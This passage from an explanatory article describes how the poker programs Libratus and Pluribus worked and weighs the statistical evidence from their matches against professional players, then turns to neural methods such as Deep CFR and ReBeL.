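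The same team then improved the method with a faster variant of CFR, more iterations, a larger search and far more training data. The resulting program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 86 mbb/g.

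## Libratus and its 2017 match against four professionals

Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four specialists in January 2017 and won by an average of 147 mbb/g. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had helped to build Claudico, wrote the new program from scratch. Unlike DeepStack, Libratus mostly relies on a stored strategy in the first two betting rounds and computes a new one in the last two. It also extended the stored strategy every night during the match.

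### The blueprint

The first part of Libratus is its blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that the program computes in advance and refines later. In *Libratus*, a short paper for a conference demonstration, Brown and Sandholm report that their abstraction reduced the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹².

The abstraction keeps every hand separate before the flop and on the flop. On the turn, it sorts 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, about 22 per bucket. On the river, it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, about 1,900 per bucket. This coarseness matters less because Libratus doesn't follow the blueprint on the turn or river, and only uses it to estimate how much each hand is worth.

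Most of the bet sizes came from studying what the best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition had bet. An optimisation algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions of a hand. The abstraction included more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, so that fewer of the opponent's real bets would need rounding.

Libratus computed the blueprint with a form of Monte Carlo CFR that tries every action of one player but samples the other's.

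Much of this work goes into actions that are clearly bad. Regret matching already gives them a probability of zero, but the algorithm still explores them and everything that could follow. Libratus therefore skipped many of them in roughly the second half of the computation. If an action's regret *R* is below a negative threshold *C*, the algorithm explores it with probability

*K* / (*K* + *C* − *R*)

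where *K* is a positive constant. With *K* = 100 and *C* = −200, for example, an action with a regret of −300 gets explored half the time, and one with a regret of −1,100 gets explored one time in ten. A minimum probability ensures that no action disappears for good. Brown and Sandholm found that this pruning made the algorithm three times as fast.

Pruning also improved the strategy within each bucket. All the hands in a bucket share one strategy, so an update for one hand changes how the others are played. With pruning, the algorithm rarely visits situations that only a bad player would reach, so those situations influence the shared strategy less.

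### Solving the rest of the hand

The second part takes over on the turn, or earlier if nobody can bet any more. Libratus builds a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, with many bet sizes and no grouping of cards, and solves it with an optimised form of CFR+.

Like DeepStack, Libratus solves a modified game in which the opponent can either play on or take a stored value for their hand. It gets these values from the blueprint. When it first reaches the turn, however, it assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, as Claudico's endgame solver did. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" solving, because an opponent can exploit the assumption by playing differently. They used it once per hand because it often works well and needs less stored information.

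Each time the opponent bets after that, Libratus solves the rest of the hand again with the exact bet included. For each opposing hand, the stored value is now what the opponent could have earned from the best action already in the abstraction. If the opponent can't earn more than this with any hand, an unusual bet size gains them nothing. Brown and Sandholm call this repeated process nested subgame solving.

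Computing the strategy during play also let Libratus vary its own bets. At the start of this phase in each hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%. A pot-size bet could become 95% of the pot in one hand and 106% in the next, so its opponents had to keep adjusting.

In the first two rounds, Libratus still usually rounded the opponent's bet to a listed size, as Claudico had, but the errors were smaller because its blueprint included many more sizes for those rounds. DeepStack's design has the advantage of responding to the exact bet from the first action onwards.

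### Crediting the opponent's mistakes

Re-solving is safe if no opposing hand can earn more than it could against the old strategy. This condition is stricter than necessary because it also covers hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded.

The coin game from the previous section shows the problem. If the second player's blueprint guesses heads half the time, playing on is worth nothing on average, whether the coin is heads or tails. The first player will therefore sell heads for 50 cents and play on with tails, earning an average of 25 cents across the two cases.

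If the second player now tries to improve by guessing heads with probability *q*, playing on is worth 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. Under the strict condition, neither value may rise above zero, so *q* has to stay at 1/2 and the second player cannot improve.

But a first player who plays on with heads has already given up the 50 cents from selling, so the second player can let the value of playing on with heads rise to 0.50 without making it better than selling. The condition for heads becomes 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0.50, which allows any *q* from 1/4 to 1/2, including the best strategy, 1/4. One rule is to choose the *q* in this range that makes the smaller of the two safety margins as large as possible. That gives *q* = 3/8 and halves the first player's average winnings to 12.5 cents.

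Libratus gives the same kind of credit in poker. Brown and Sandholm use the example of a seven and a two of different suits, generally considered the worst starting hand. An opponent who reaches the turn with this hand has already made a mistake, because they should have folded before the flop. Libratus can let the hand earn slightly more on the turn, as long as folding would still have been better, and defend more effectively against hands the opponent is likely to have.

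The program has to limit this credit because the same mistake can lead to many different public cards. Brown and Sandholm show that the credit, averaged over all those cards, must not exceed the amount the mistake loses, or the mistake could become profitable.

Libratus also departs from the strict condition by estimating what each opposing hand would earn against the best strategy available to the program. Earlier safe methods used an upper limit on those earnings, which made their play too cautious. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the solution is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that best strategy. The proof of this bound covers a particular version of safe solving, so it doesn't extend to the unsafe calculation on the turn.

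A blueprint's value estimates can be accurate even when its strategy is poor. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. One seat's strategy lost 112 mbb/g to a best response, although perfect play from that seat loses only 37 mbb/g. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g for the value of the game, close to the correct 37.

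### The self-improver

The third part of Libratus filled gaps in the blueprint overnight. After each day of the match, it selected bet sizes that its four opponents had often used before the flop and that were far from any size in the blueprint, then computed a response to each. If the calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the result to its strategy. The available computers could usually handle three new sizes in 24 hours, or fewer than 60 over the whole match.

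The players' bets determined which situations Libratus analyzed, but it then searched mostly for near-equilibrium play that would work against anyone, rather than for ways to exploit the players' habits.

Libratus used two types of calculation for a new bet size, and the second was a partial exception. In the first, the simulated opponent could choose between the new size and a standard one. The second left out the standard size, which came close to assuming that the opponent always bet the new size. Brown and Sandholm describe the second type as riskier and even exploitative, and Libratus used its results only if the opponent did bet that size most of the time.

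### Exploitability in smaller games

Nobody could calculate Libratus's exploitability in full no-limit hold'em, so Brown and Sandholm tested its solving methods on games with two or three betting rounds and only a few bet sizes. In each test, they solved an abstraction, then re-solved the last round without grouping cards. The table shows exploitability in mbb/g. "Strict" is the re-solving method from Alberta, and "relaxed" uses estimates and credit for the opponent's mistakes.

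| Game | Buckets in last round | Blueprint only | Unsafe | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round | 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 10.2 |
| Small two-round | 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Large two-round | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 49.3 |
| Large two-round | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Three-round | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 116.8 |
| Three-round | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 72.6 |

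The relaxed method produced a less exploitable strategy than the strict one in every case. Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in five of the six tests, but in the other test its strategy was almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. That unpredictability is the main reason to prefer a safe method.

The relaxed method also allows for errors in its estimates. Suppose a new strategy would lower the value of one opposing hand by 10 chips but raise another's by 0.01. A strict rule would reject it, even though 0.01 is well within the estimates' uncertainty. Brown and Sandholm instead treated each stored value as a range. When they removed only the credit for mistakes, exploitability usually rose by just a few per cent, so most of the improvement over the strict method came from the estimates and the allowance for errors.

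The two papers give different figures for one game. The *Science* article on Libratus reports 91.3, 5.51 and 22.6 mbb/g for what appears to be the small two-round game with 30,000 buckets, which are ten times the figures in the table. The lower figures are more plausible, because 91.3 would make that blueprint worse than the one with 200 buckets. The ratios between the methods are the same in both sets.

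Another experiment measured how exploitable a player becomes by rounding an opponent's bets. One player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, while the other had a strategy that left out the three-quarter bet. When the second player rounded that bet at random to a size the strategy included, the strategy was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Solving the rest of the hand again after each such bet reduced this to 119 mbb/g with the best safe method.

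### The test against Baby Tartanian8

In the full game, Brown and Sandholm first tested Libratus against their own Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), and positive numbers mean Libratus won.

| Version of Libratus | Result |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed in later rounds | +18 ± 21 |
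| Nested solving, only bet sizes known to Baby Tartanian8 | +59 ± 28 |
| Nested solving as in the match | +63 ± 28 |

Without search, Libratus was no better than Baby Tartanian8, the previous year's champion. Nested solving improved its result by about 67 mbb/g, with a margin of error of around 32. Libratus did almost as well when it used only bet sizes included in Baby Tartanian8's strategy, so Baby Tartanian8's trouble with other sizes can't explain the improvement.

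Libratus's win of 63 mbb/g over Baby Tartanian8 was large for computer poker competition, where Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb/g. But all these programs were built on abstraction and CFR, and Baby Tartanian8 never changed its strategy in response to an opponent, whereas people could study Libratus and look for mistakes.

### The match at Rivers Casino

The match began on 11 January at the Pittsburgh casino where Claudico had played (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in “Brains Vs. AI”*) and lasted 20 days. Jason Les and Dong Kim returned after playing in the 2015 match, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. Brown and Sandholm ranked all four among the ten best heads-up no-limit specialists.

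The blinds, the stacks and the duplicate format were the same as in the Claudico match, and again the chips had no cash value. Two players sat in public view and the other two in a separate room, where they weren't allowed phones.

The players shared $200,000. Each received $20,000, and each player's share of the remaining $120,000 depended on how far they finished ahead of the player with the worst result. The table assumes that each played 30,000 hands and that the organisers divided the $120,000 in direct proportion to those leads.

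| Player | Chips | Result (mbb/g) | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | −85,649 | −29 | about $74,300 |
| Daniel McAulay | −277,657 | −93 | about $61,200 |
| Jimmy Chou | −522,857 | −174 | about $44,400 |
| Jason Les | −880,087 | −293 | $20,000 |
| All four | −1,766,250 | −147 | $200,000 |

Libratus's win rate was almost three times what a professional aims for, and too large to attribute to luck. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for the overall result, which corresponds to a margin of error of roughly 80 mbb/g.

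Libratus also finished ahead of every player individually, but those results are less certain. Over 30,000 hands, the margin of error is at least 160 mbb/g. Les clearly lost, Chou's result is borderline, and Kim's loss is small enough that he may have played about as well as Libratus.

The prize rules gave the players a reason to keep trying even after the match was lost, because each could still earn more by gaining on the others. However, the rules gave them no extra money for beating the program. If all four had lost another 100,000 chips, nobody's prize would have changed.

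### The search for weaknesses

The humans never led, though they came close on the sixth day, according to TribLive's *CMU team publishes paper on how their poker playing AI beat the best humans* (2017). By the end of the 16th day, Libratus was ahead by 1,194,402 chips. It won another 571,848, almost a third of its final total, in the last four days of the 20-day match.

The four players analysed Libratus's play together and tried to find bets that it handled badly. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose computers ran Libratus, both the program and the players revised their strategies each night. In remarks quoted by GeekWire, Chou told Carnegie Mellon that he was most surprised by Libratus's ability to "learn every day and get better".

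The scores don't show whether Libratus improved during the match. At 6,000 hands a day, it won about 124 mbb/g over the first 16 days and 238 over the last four. But the margin of error for the last four days is around 180 mbb/g, so the increase could easily be luck. The close score on the sixth day is also weak evidence of early problems, because the margin of error at that point was still almost 150 mbb/g.

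Les was struck by the size of some bets, saying Libratus would go all-in for $19,000 with about $2,000 in the pot. Unlike Claudico's endgame solver, Libratus treated every hand separately in the later rounds, so it could choose its bluffs based on the exact cards it held. Kim said during the match that playing Libratus felt like playing someone who could see his cards.

### How much computing it took

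Brown and Sandholm give a total of about 25 million core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.

| Phase | Core-hours |
|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Blueprint | 6 million |
| Nested solving | 3 million |
| Self-improver | 3 million |

The three parts of Libratus used about 12 million core-hours, not counting experiments, which included work that never became part of the final program. If all the experiments came before the match, preparation took 19 million core-hours and the match took 6 million. The commonly cited figures, more than 15 million core-hours to build Libratus and another 4 million during the match, are therefore probably too low.

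The core-hour totals probably include idle processor cores. The self-improver ran on 196 computers with 28 cores each but used only 14 cores per computer. Twenty days of continuous running comes to 2.6 million core-hours if all the cores are counted, close to the reported 3 million, but only 1.3 million if idle cores are excluded.

Libratus's blueprint needed somewhat less computing than Cepheus, which used 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core-hours. But Libratus used an unusual amount of computing during play, with 50 computers for each game, whereas DeepStack needed one graphics card. Later work showed that strong play didn't require this much hardware. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, from the Libratus group, describes a program that beat earlier top programs with orders of magnitude less computing.

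### Objections to the result

Four players are a small sample, however many hands they play. The margin of error of 80 mbb/g covers luck in the match, but not how other specialists would have done. If we treat the four results as a random sample of top players, the margin of error for the average is about 180 mbb/g, wide enough that the interval includes zero. This is cautious, since much of the difference between the four was probably luck. All four lost, and most other professionals were weaker. The match is convincing evidence that Libratus could beat this team, and good evidence that it was stronger than a typical top specialist, but a particular player might still have matched it.

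The match also tested only one version of the game, with 200 big blinds at the start of every hand. In ordinary cash games and tournaments, stacks change from hand to hand. Brown and Sandholm's algorithms don't depend on a particular stack size, but the blueprint does. Libratus would have needed a new blueprint for much deeper or shallower stacks, and the result is little evidence of how well it would have played with them.

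The program also changed during the match, which complicates the result. The p-value treats all the hands as independent results from the same contest, but by the last day Libratus had responses that it lacked on the first. Brown and Sandholm reply that both sides adapted, and that a win of this size over 120,000 hands is "massive and unambiguous" anyway. They are right about who won, but they didn't run a second version without the nightly updates, so nobody can tell how much the self-improver contributed or whether the players would eventually have found a way to beat a fixed program.

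Outside researchers couldn't easily check, either. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but kept the program private because people play heads-up no-limit for money. They had also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company in which they had a financial interest. In a second demonstration paper, also titled *Libratus*, they offered conference visitors the chance to play against it, but a few casual hands can't replace a controlled test.

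Libratus's results against human players are stronger evidence than DeepStack's because its opponents were elite specialists with a real incentive to play well. Libratus had also beaten the previous champion program. But DeepStack's study used AIVAT to get a margin of error half as large as Libratus's from far fewer hands. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with local best response, while the *Science* article on Libratus reports no equivalent test in the full game. Neither team reported a match between the two programs, so the results don't settle which was better.

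## Pluribus and six-player no-limit hold'em

Libratus beat its opponents in two-player games, but most people play no-limit hold'em at larger tables. In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a six-player program they had built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. It came out ahead of professionals in two experiments, although the theory behind the two-player programs did not guarantee that its approach would work with six players.

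### Equilibrium with more than two players

Every six-player game has an equilibrium, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Even with two players, no known method solves all games in polynomial time when the players' interests aren't directly opposed. Adding a passive third player who covers the wins and losses turns any such game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve. Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the best complete algorithms can handle only a few strategies per player.

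Even a player who found an equilibrium might not benefit from it. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose three people play it on a ring marked like a clock, where any three evenly spaced points form an equilibrium. Ann is thinking of 12, 4 and 8, and picks 12. Bob is thinking of 1, 5 and 9, and picks 5. Cara is thinking of 2, 6 and 10, and picks 10. Ann is two hours from Cara, but she could be three and a half hours from both rivals if she moved to half past one. Each player chose a point from an equilibrium, but the three choices together don't form one. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

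Exploitability also stops being a useful measure without the two-player guarantee against losing, and researchers have had to find substitutes. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) scored programs for three to six players by how closely they agreed with a rule of thumb. The rule treats the opponents' hands as independent, so a hand with a 60% chance of beating one opponent is given a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of beating five. Close agreement with such a rule is weak evidence that a program would win money.

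Brown and Sandholm chose a practical goal instead, which was to build a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

### The blueprint

Pluribus started from random play and computed its blueprint without data from human games, using the same form of Monte Carlo CFR as Libratus. With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it still eliminates any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

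*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how a version of Linear CFR reduced the influence of the early, almost random iterations. Every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes, the program multiplied its stored regrets by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* was the number of ten-minute periods completed. This halved the regrets after the first period and cut them by a third after the second. By the end, the first ten minutes counted one fortieth as much as the last ten.

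After 200 minutes, the program also began to skip actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of iterations, as Libratus had done in a slightly different form. It did not skip actions on the river or actions that ended the hand, because doing so saved little or brought no benefit. Skipping helps more at a six-player table because good players fold most of their hands immediately, so a smaller part of the game tree matters.

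Pluribus's blueprint was far coarser than Libratus's. It kept all 169 types of starting hand separate but used only 200 buckets in each later round, whereas Libratus used either more than a million buckets or no grouping at all. On the flop, an average Pluribus bucket covered 6,434 different situations. A coarse blueprint was enough because Pluribus normally follows it only before the flop.

### Why one value at the edge fails

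Pluribus always computes a new strategy during play from the flop onwards. When Libratus did this, it solved the game through to the end of the hand, but each extra player makes the remaining game much larger. Brown and Sandholm thought a useful search on the flop with more than three players would probably be impossible unless it stopped before the end of the hand.

A search that stops before the end of the game needs values for the situations where it stops. Rock-paper-scissors shows why one number per situation, which is enough in chess, isn't enough when information is hidden. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and the search stops right after that choice. The table gives the first player's result against different ways the opponent might continue.

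| First player | Equal mixture | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, if the program evaluates its moves against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move equally often, every move is worth zero on average. It might then play rock every time, and lose every round once the opponent switches to paper.

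*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any round with scissors counts double. The right mixture is now 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, but the values at the edge of the search are still all zero, so a program can't use them alone to distinguish the variant from the ordinary game.

DeepStack's networks dealt with this by giving values that depend on both players' ranges, but training them takes even more computation with more players. Pluribus instead lets the players choose how they will continue once the search stops. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can choose among the last three columns will exploit any preference for one option, so the search has to choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

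### The four continuation strategies

Pluribus lets each player still in the hand choose among four continuation strategies, or any mixture of them. These are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. To make the version that folds more, Pluribus multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by five and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the new version folds about 56%, calls 28% and raises 17%.

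Each player chooses a strategy for the rest of the hand without seeing the others' choices, and must make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart. Pluribus then estimates the result by playing out the hand with those strategies. CFR treats the choice as one more action, so it searches for a strategy that still works well when opponents change how they play later.

Four continuation strategies are a small sample of what an opponent might do. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) proves that this kind of search reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if it has enough continuation strategies, and finds that a very small number gives strong play in practice. There is no such proof for six players.

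An earlier two-player program by the same researchers gave the choice only to the opponent. This was sound in theory, but it made the opponent too powerful and the program too cautious, so Pluribus gives the choice to every player, including itself.

The search often doesn't need these continuations, because on the turn and river it runs to the end of the hand. It also does this on the flop if only two players reached the flop. With more players, a search on the flop stops at the turn or right after the second raise, whichever comes first.

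### A plan for every hand

Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, then looks up the action for its actual cards. If it planned for its actual cards alone, it might bet whenever it held the best possible hand and check otherwise, and its opponents could then fold to every bet. By planning for all its hands together, it can mix in enough bluffs to make calling worthwhile, as the second player does with the jack in Kuhn's game.

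This requires an estimate of every player's range, which Pluribus updates by Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round. It assumes that its opponents have been playing the strategy it computed for them. Libratus used this "unsafe" approach when it first reached the turn. Brown and Sandholm preferred it because it tends to win more in direct matches and runs about four times faster than the safe methods in six-player poker, where it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded.

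Pluribus reduces the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the betting round rather than at the latest decision. Opponents in the search can then change their play from the start of the round, while Pluribus keeps its own earlier actions fixed for the hand it actually holds. Like Libratus, Pluribus adds any bet that is missing from the search and searches again. Before the flop, it does this only when the raise is more than one big blind away from every listed size and at most four players remain. Otherwise, it translates the bet with the same formula as Claudico.

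### Eight days and $144

The blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Libratus's blueprint had needed about 480 times as many core-hours. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at the rates cloud companies charged for spare capacity. That figure covers the final run but not the development of the program.

During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with 28 cores in total and less than 128 gigabytes of memory, whereas Libratus had used 100 processors. A search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When six copies of Pluribus played each other, they averaged 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

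Brown and Sandholm attribute most of the reduction in computing and memory to depth-limited search, which they think cut the amount needed for six-player poker by at least five orders of magnitude. They estimate that discounting early iterations made computing the blueprint three times as fast, and that their changes to skipping made it twice as fast. They also reserved memory for a betting sequence only when it first came up, which more than halved the memory needed because over a third of the 665 million possible sequences never came up. All of these figures are estimates, because testing each change against people would have cost too much.

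Together, the two speed-ups give a factor of six, a small part of the 480-fold difference from Libratus. Much of the rest presumably comes from the coarser blueprint, which was good enough because the search replaced it after the first round.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. The group included all four of Libratus's opponents, as well as Linus Loeliger and Greg Merson, a former winner of the World Series of Poker's main event. The professionals played online under aliases, usually at four or more tables at once. They knew which player was Pluribus but not who the other humans were.

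In the second experiment, one human faced five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who held four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events, each played 5,000 hands at home. The copies couldn't deliberately coordinate, because Pluribus never adapts to its opponents and has no information about who they are.

| | Five professionals, one Pluribus | One professional, five copies |
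|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 10,000 in total |
| Pay | $50,000, divided by performance | $2,000 each, and $2,000 more for the better result |
| Pluribus's win rate (mbb/g) | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The win rates are corrected with AIVAT. In the first experiment, each professional earned $1 per hand, plus or minus half a cent for every mbb/g won or lost, with a minimum of $0.40 and a maximum of $1.60. This gave the players an incentive similar to that of a normal cash game without risking their own money. Facebook funded the payments.

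In the second experiment, Elias lost 40 mbb/g, with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20. Ferguson's loss is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.107). Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have done better because of luck, skill or a habit of folding in unfamiliar situations, but the difference between the two players' results could easily be due to luck alone.

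Pluribus learned its strategy without human examples. Early in training it tried limping, which means calling the big blind instead of raising, but it gradually gave this up except in the small blind, where a player has already put in half the amount needed to call. This agrees with conventional advice. But Pluribus made many more "donk bets" than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by opening the betting in a round after ending the previous one with a call, and players generally consider it a mistake.

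### How strong is the evidence?

Carnegie Mellon University quoted Sandholm as saying that Pluribus had "achieved superhuman performance at multiplayer poker". Facebook AI called the results a decisive margin of victory and said that, if each chip were worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand against the five professionals. The 95% margin of error on that figure is about $5.

Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided test would give the first experiment a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Carnegie Mellon had called Claudico's defeat a "statistical tie" on evidence of roughly this strength. The second experiment's result is significant under either test. Luck is unlikely to explain both results, because if Pluribus had no advantage in either format, the chance of a combined result this good,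 with the experiments weighted equally, would be only about 0.002.

This conclusion depends on AIVAT, because Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals before the correction. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* gives the raw result from the published hands as −70 mbb/g, with a standard error of 88. The margin of error is about 172 mbb/g, so the raw result is still compatible with a solid win. If the corrected result is right, Pluribus had about 118 mbb/g of bad luck, which would happen roughly one time in 12. Without AIVAT, the experiment would have needed about 120,000 hands to reach the same precision.

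Outsiders can't fully check the correction because it requires the probability of every action Pluribus might have taken, and the published records contain only the actions it took. When Kim and Sandholm corrected the same hands for card luck alone, their estimates ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/g, all with standard errors of at least 75. They warned against choosing AIVAT's value estimates after seeing the hands, but they called the 2019 results correct and knew of no study that had made this mistake. Sandholm co-wrote both papers, so their judgment isn't independent confirmation, but nothing in the raw data suggests that the correction was wrong.

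A positive win rate also doesn't show that Pluribus was better than every human at the table. Its 48 mbb/g came from five opponents, who lost an average of about 10 each, and the best of them could still have won more than Pluribus. The player with the most hands, 9,121, won 142 mbb/g with a standard error of 86. Six of the 13 players had positive results, but none of the 13 results was statistically significant. *SpinGPT* (2025) states that one top professional finished roughly even. If this refers to the participant who won 5 mbb/g, the margin of error was about 240. Fortune (2019) named Merson among the players Pluribus beat, but the individual results can't establish that it beat him.

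The experiment with five copies has a different weakness. The copies' strategies developed together, so they may suit one another in a way that a human's strategy does not. A lone human could therefore lose to them without being a worse player in general. The first experiment better tests how Pluribus plays at an ordinary table, although its result is less certain.

Ten thousand hands also gave the professionals little time to look for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the players found none, but the results are uncertain enough that a considerable change could have gone undetected. Libratus's opponents had played 120,000 hands and studied them together every night. The players who faced Pluribus didn't know each other's identities and had agreed not to discuss the experiment with anyone until it ended.

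Every player started every hand with 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm fixed the stacks for the same statistical reason as in the computer competition, and chose 100 big blinds because it is the standard buy-in. As with Libratus, the results provide no evidence about how well Pluribus would handle the changing stacks of a real cash game.

Nobody has published a worst-case test of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that unsafe search can produce highly exploitable strategies, and that playing the last CFR iteration instead of the average could make this worse. They argue that unsafe search usually produces strategies with low exploitability in two-player games when it starts just after a new public card, and that Pluribus is too unpredictable to exploit in practice. The results against professionals are consistent with that, but competition programs had also done well in matches before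 local best response beat them by thousands of mbb/g. Other researchers couldn't run a similar test on Pluribus because its creators kept the code private, as they had with Libratus.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus could beat a table of elite professionals under these conditions, but weaker evidence that it was better than the best six-player specialist or that it would have kept beating people who had months to study it.

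### Later matches

No later public match against professionals appears to have repeated or extended the result. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker" because this had been the final milestone. The more recent *GTO Wizard Benchmark* also uses AIVAT and lets researchers test their programs against a strong opponent, but it covers only the two-player game.

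Newer six-player contests have mostly compared AI systems with each other. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) compared language models at six-player tables and tested them heads-up against Slumbot. Each model played only 100 hands against Slumbot, so the margin of error would be around 2,500 mbb/g without a correction for luck.

In June 2026, the company dev.fun (2026) ran an open six-player tournament for AI agents with a $50,000 prize pool. It reported more than 30,000 registered agents and 1.2 million hands in the first week. The best agents were due to play the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates in a final at the end of the month. The company published these figures before the final, so they cover only games between agents.

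## Programs not built only for poker

Brown and Sandholm still had to choose how Pluribus grouped hands, which bets it considered and which continuation strategies its search could use. From 2018, researchers tried to remove more of this design work. Neural networks could replace the grouping of hands, and some of the new methods also worked in other games. In no-limit hold'em, people still chose the bet sizes. General-purpose language models were still clearly losing to a strong poker program in spring 2026.

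### Deep CFR

Ordinary CFR needs a table with an entry for every information set, which is why researchers grouped hands to make the table smaller. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the table with a neural network. Their method, Deep CFR, repeats these steps for each player in turn:

1. Go through part of the game tree many times, trying all of one player's actions but sampling the cards and the other player's actions.
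2. At each of the player's decisions, estimate the regret for every action and store the estimates in memory.
3. Train a new network to predict the stored regrets from the player's cards, the public cards and the betting.
4. Apply regret matching to the network's predictions to get the next strategy.

The network predicts an average regret instead of a total, but regret matching produces the same strategy from either. For situations the program never sampled, the network predicts from similar ones. At the end, a second network learns the average strategy.

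The researchers measured exploitability in flop hold'em, a limit game that ends after the second betting round. The game has over a billion information sets, and Deep CFR's network had 98,948 parameters. Its strategy was exploitable for 37 mbb/g summed over both seats, or 18.5 when averaged, as was done for the earlier programs. A hand-designed abstraction with 3.6 million groups was about as exploitable. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, the leading earlier neural method, reached 23.5 on the averaged measure.

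Small design choices greatly affected Deep CFR's performance. When its memory was full, it kept a random selection of all the samples it had collected. If it discarded the oldest samples instead, its strategy stopped improving. Continuing to train the same network, rather than starting a new one in each iteration, made the final strategy about 50% more exploitable.

In full limit hold'em, the researchers tested Deep CFR in matches against the earlier neural method and three strategies from ordinary abstractions.

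| Opponent | Deep CFR's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Neural Fictitious Self-Play | +43 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 3.3 million groups | +6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 33 million groups | −6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 330 million groups | −11 ± 2 |

Cepheus had essentially solved the game four years earlier, so these results did not advance playing strength. But Deep CFR performed nearly as well as large abstractions without anyone programming in what makes a hand strong. The remaining poker knowledge was in the network's input, which described each card by rank and suit, ignored the order of the flop cards and had a slot for every possible bet.

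More computation alone can't bring Deep CFR all the way to equilibrium, because part of its regret bound depends on the network's error and doesn't shrink with more iterations. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that trying every action is also impractical in games with very many options. They reported no results for no-limit hold'em.

Several later methods addressed these problems. Single Deep CFR (2019) saves the network from each iteration and plays with one picked at random, which avoids the error of the final network. DREAM (2020) samples a single action at each decision and uses estimated values to reduce the resulting noise, much as AIVAT does for match results. ESCHER (2023) calculates regrets directly from estimated values.

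In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested four methods of this kind against five simple rule-based programs in flop hold'em. A version of Deep CFR that sampled single actions lost 7.8 ± 1.4 chips per hand, and DREAM lost 2.0 ± 3.1. The team's two new methods won 11.6 ± 1.2 and 11.3 ± 0.9, but beating simple rule-based programs is weak evidence of good poker.

### ReBeL

Programs such as AlphaZero learned chess and Go by combining search with self-play. They use search to choose moves, and the resulting games train a network that improves the next search. This method needs each position to have a definite value, but a poker situation doesn't have one when the players' ranges are unknown.

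ReBeL, which Noam Brown and three colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2020, solves this by making the ranges part of the position. Its "public belief state" contains the public cards, the betting and the probability of each hand each player could hold, assuming everyone knows the strategies in use.

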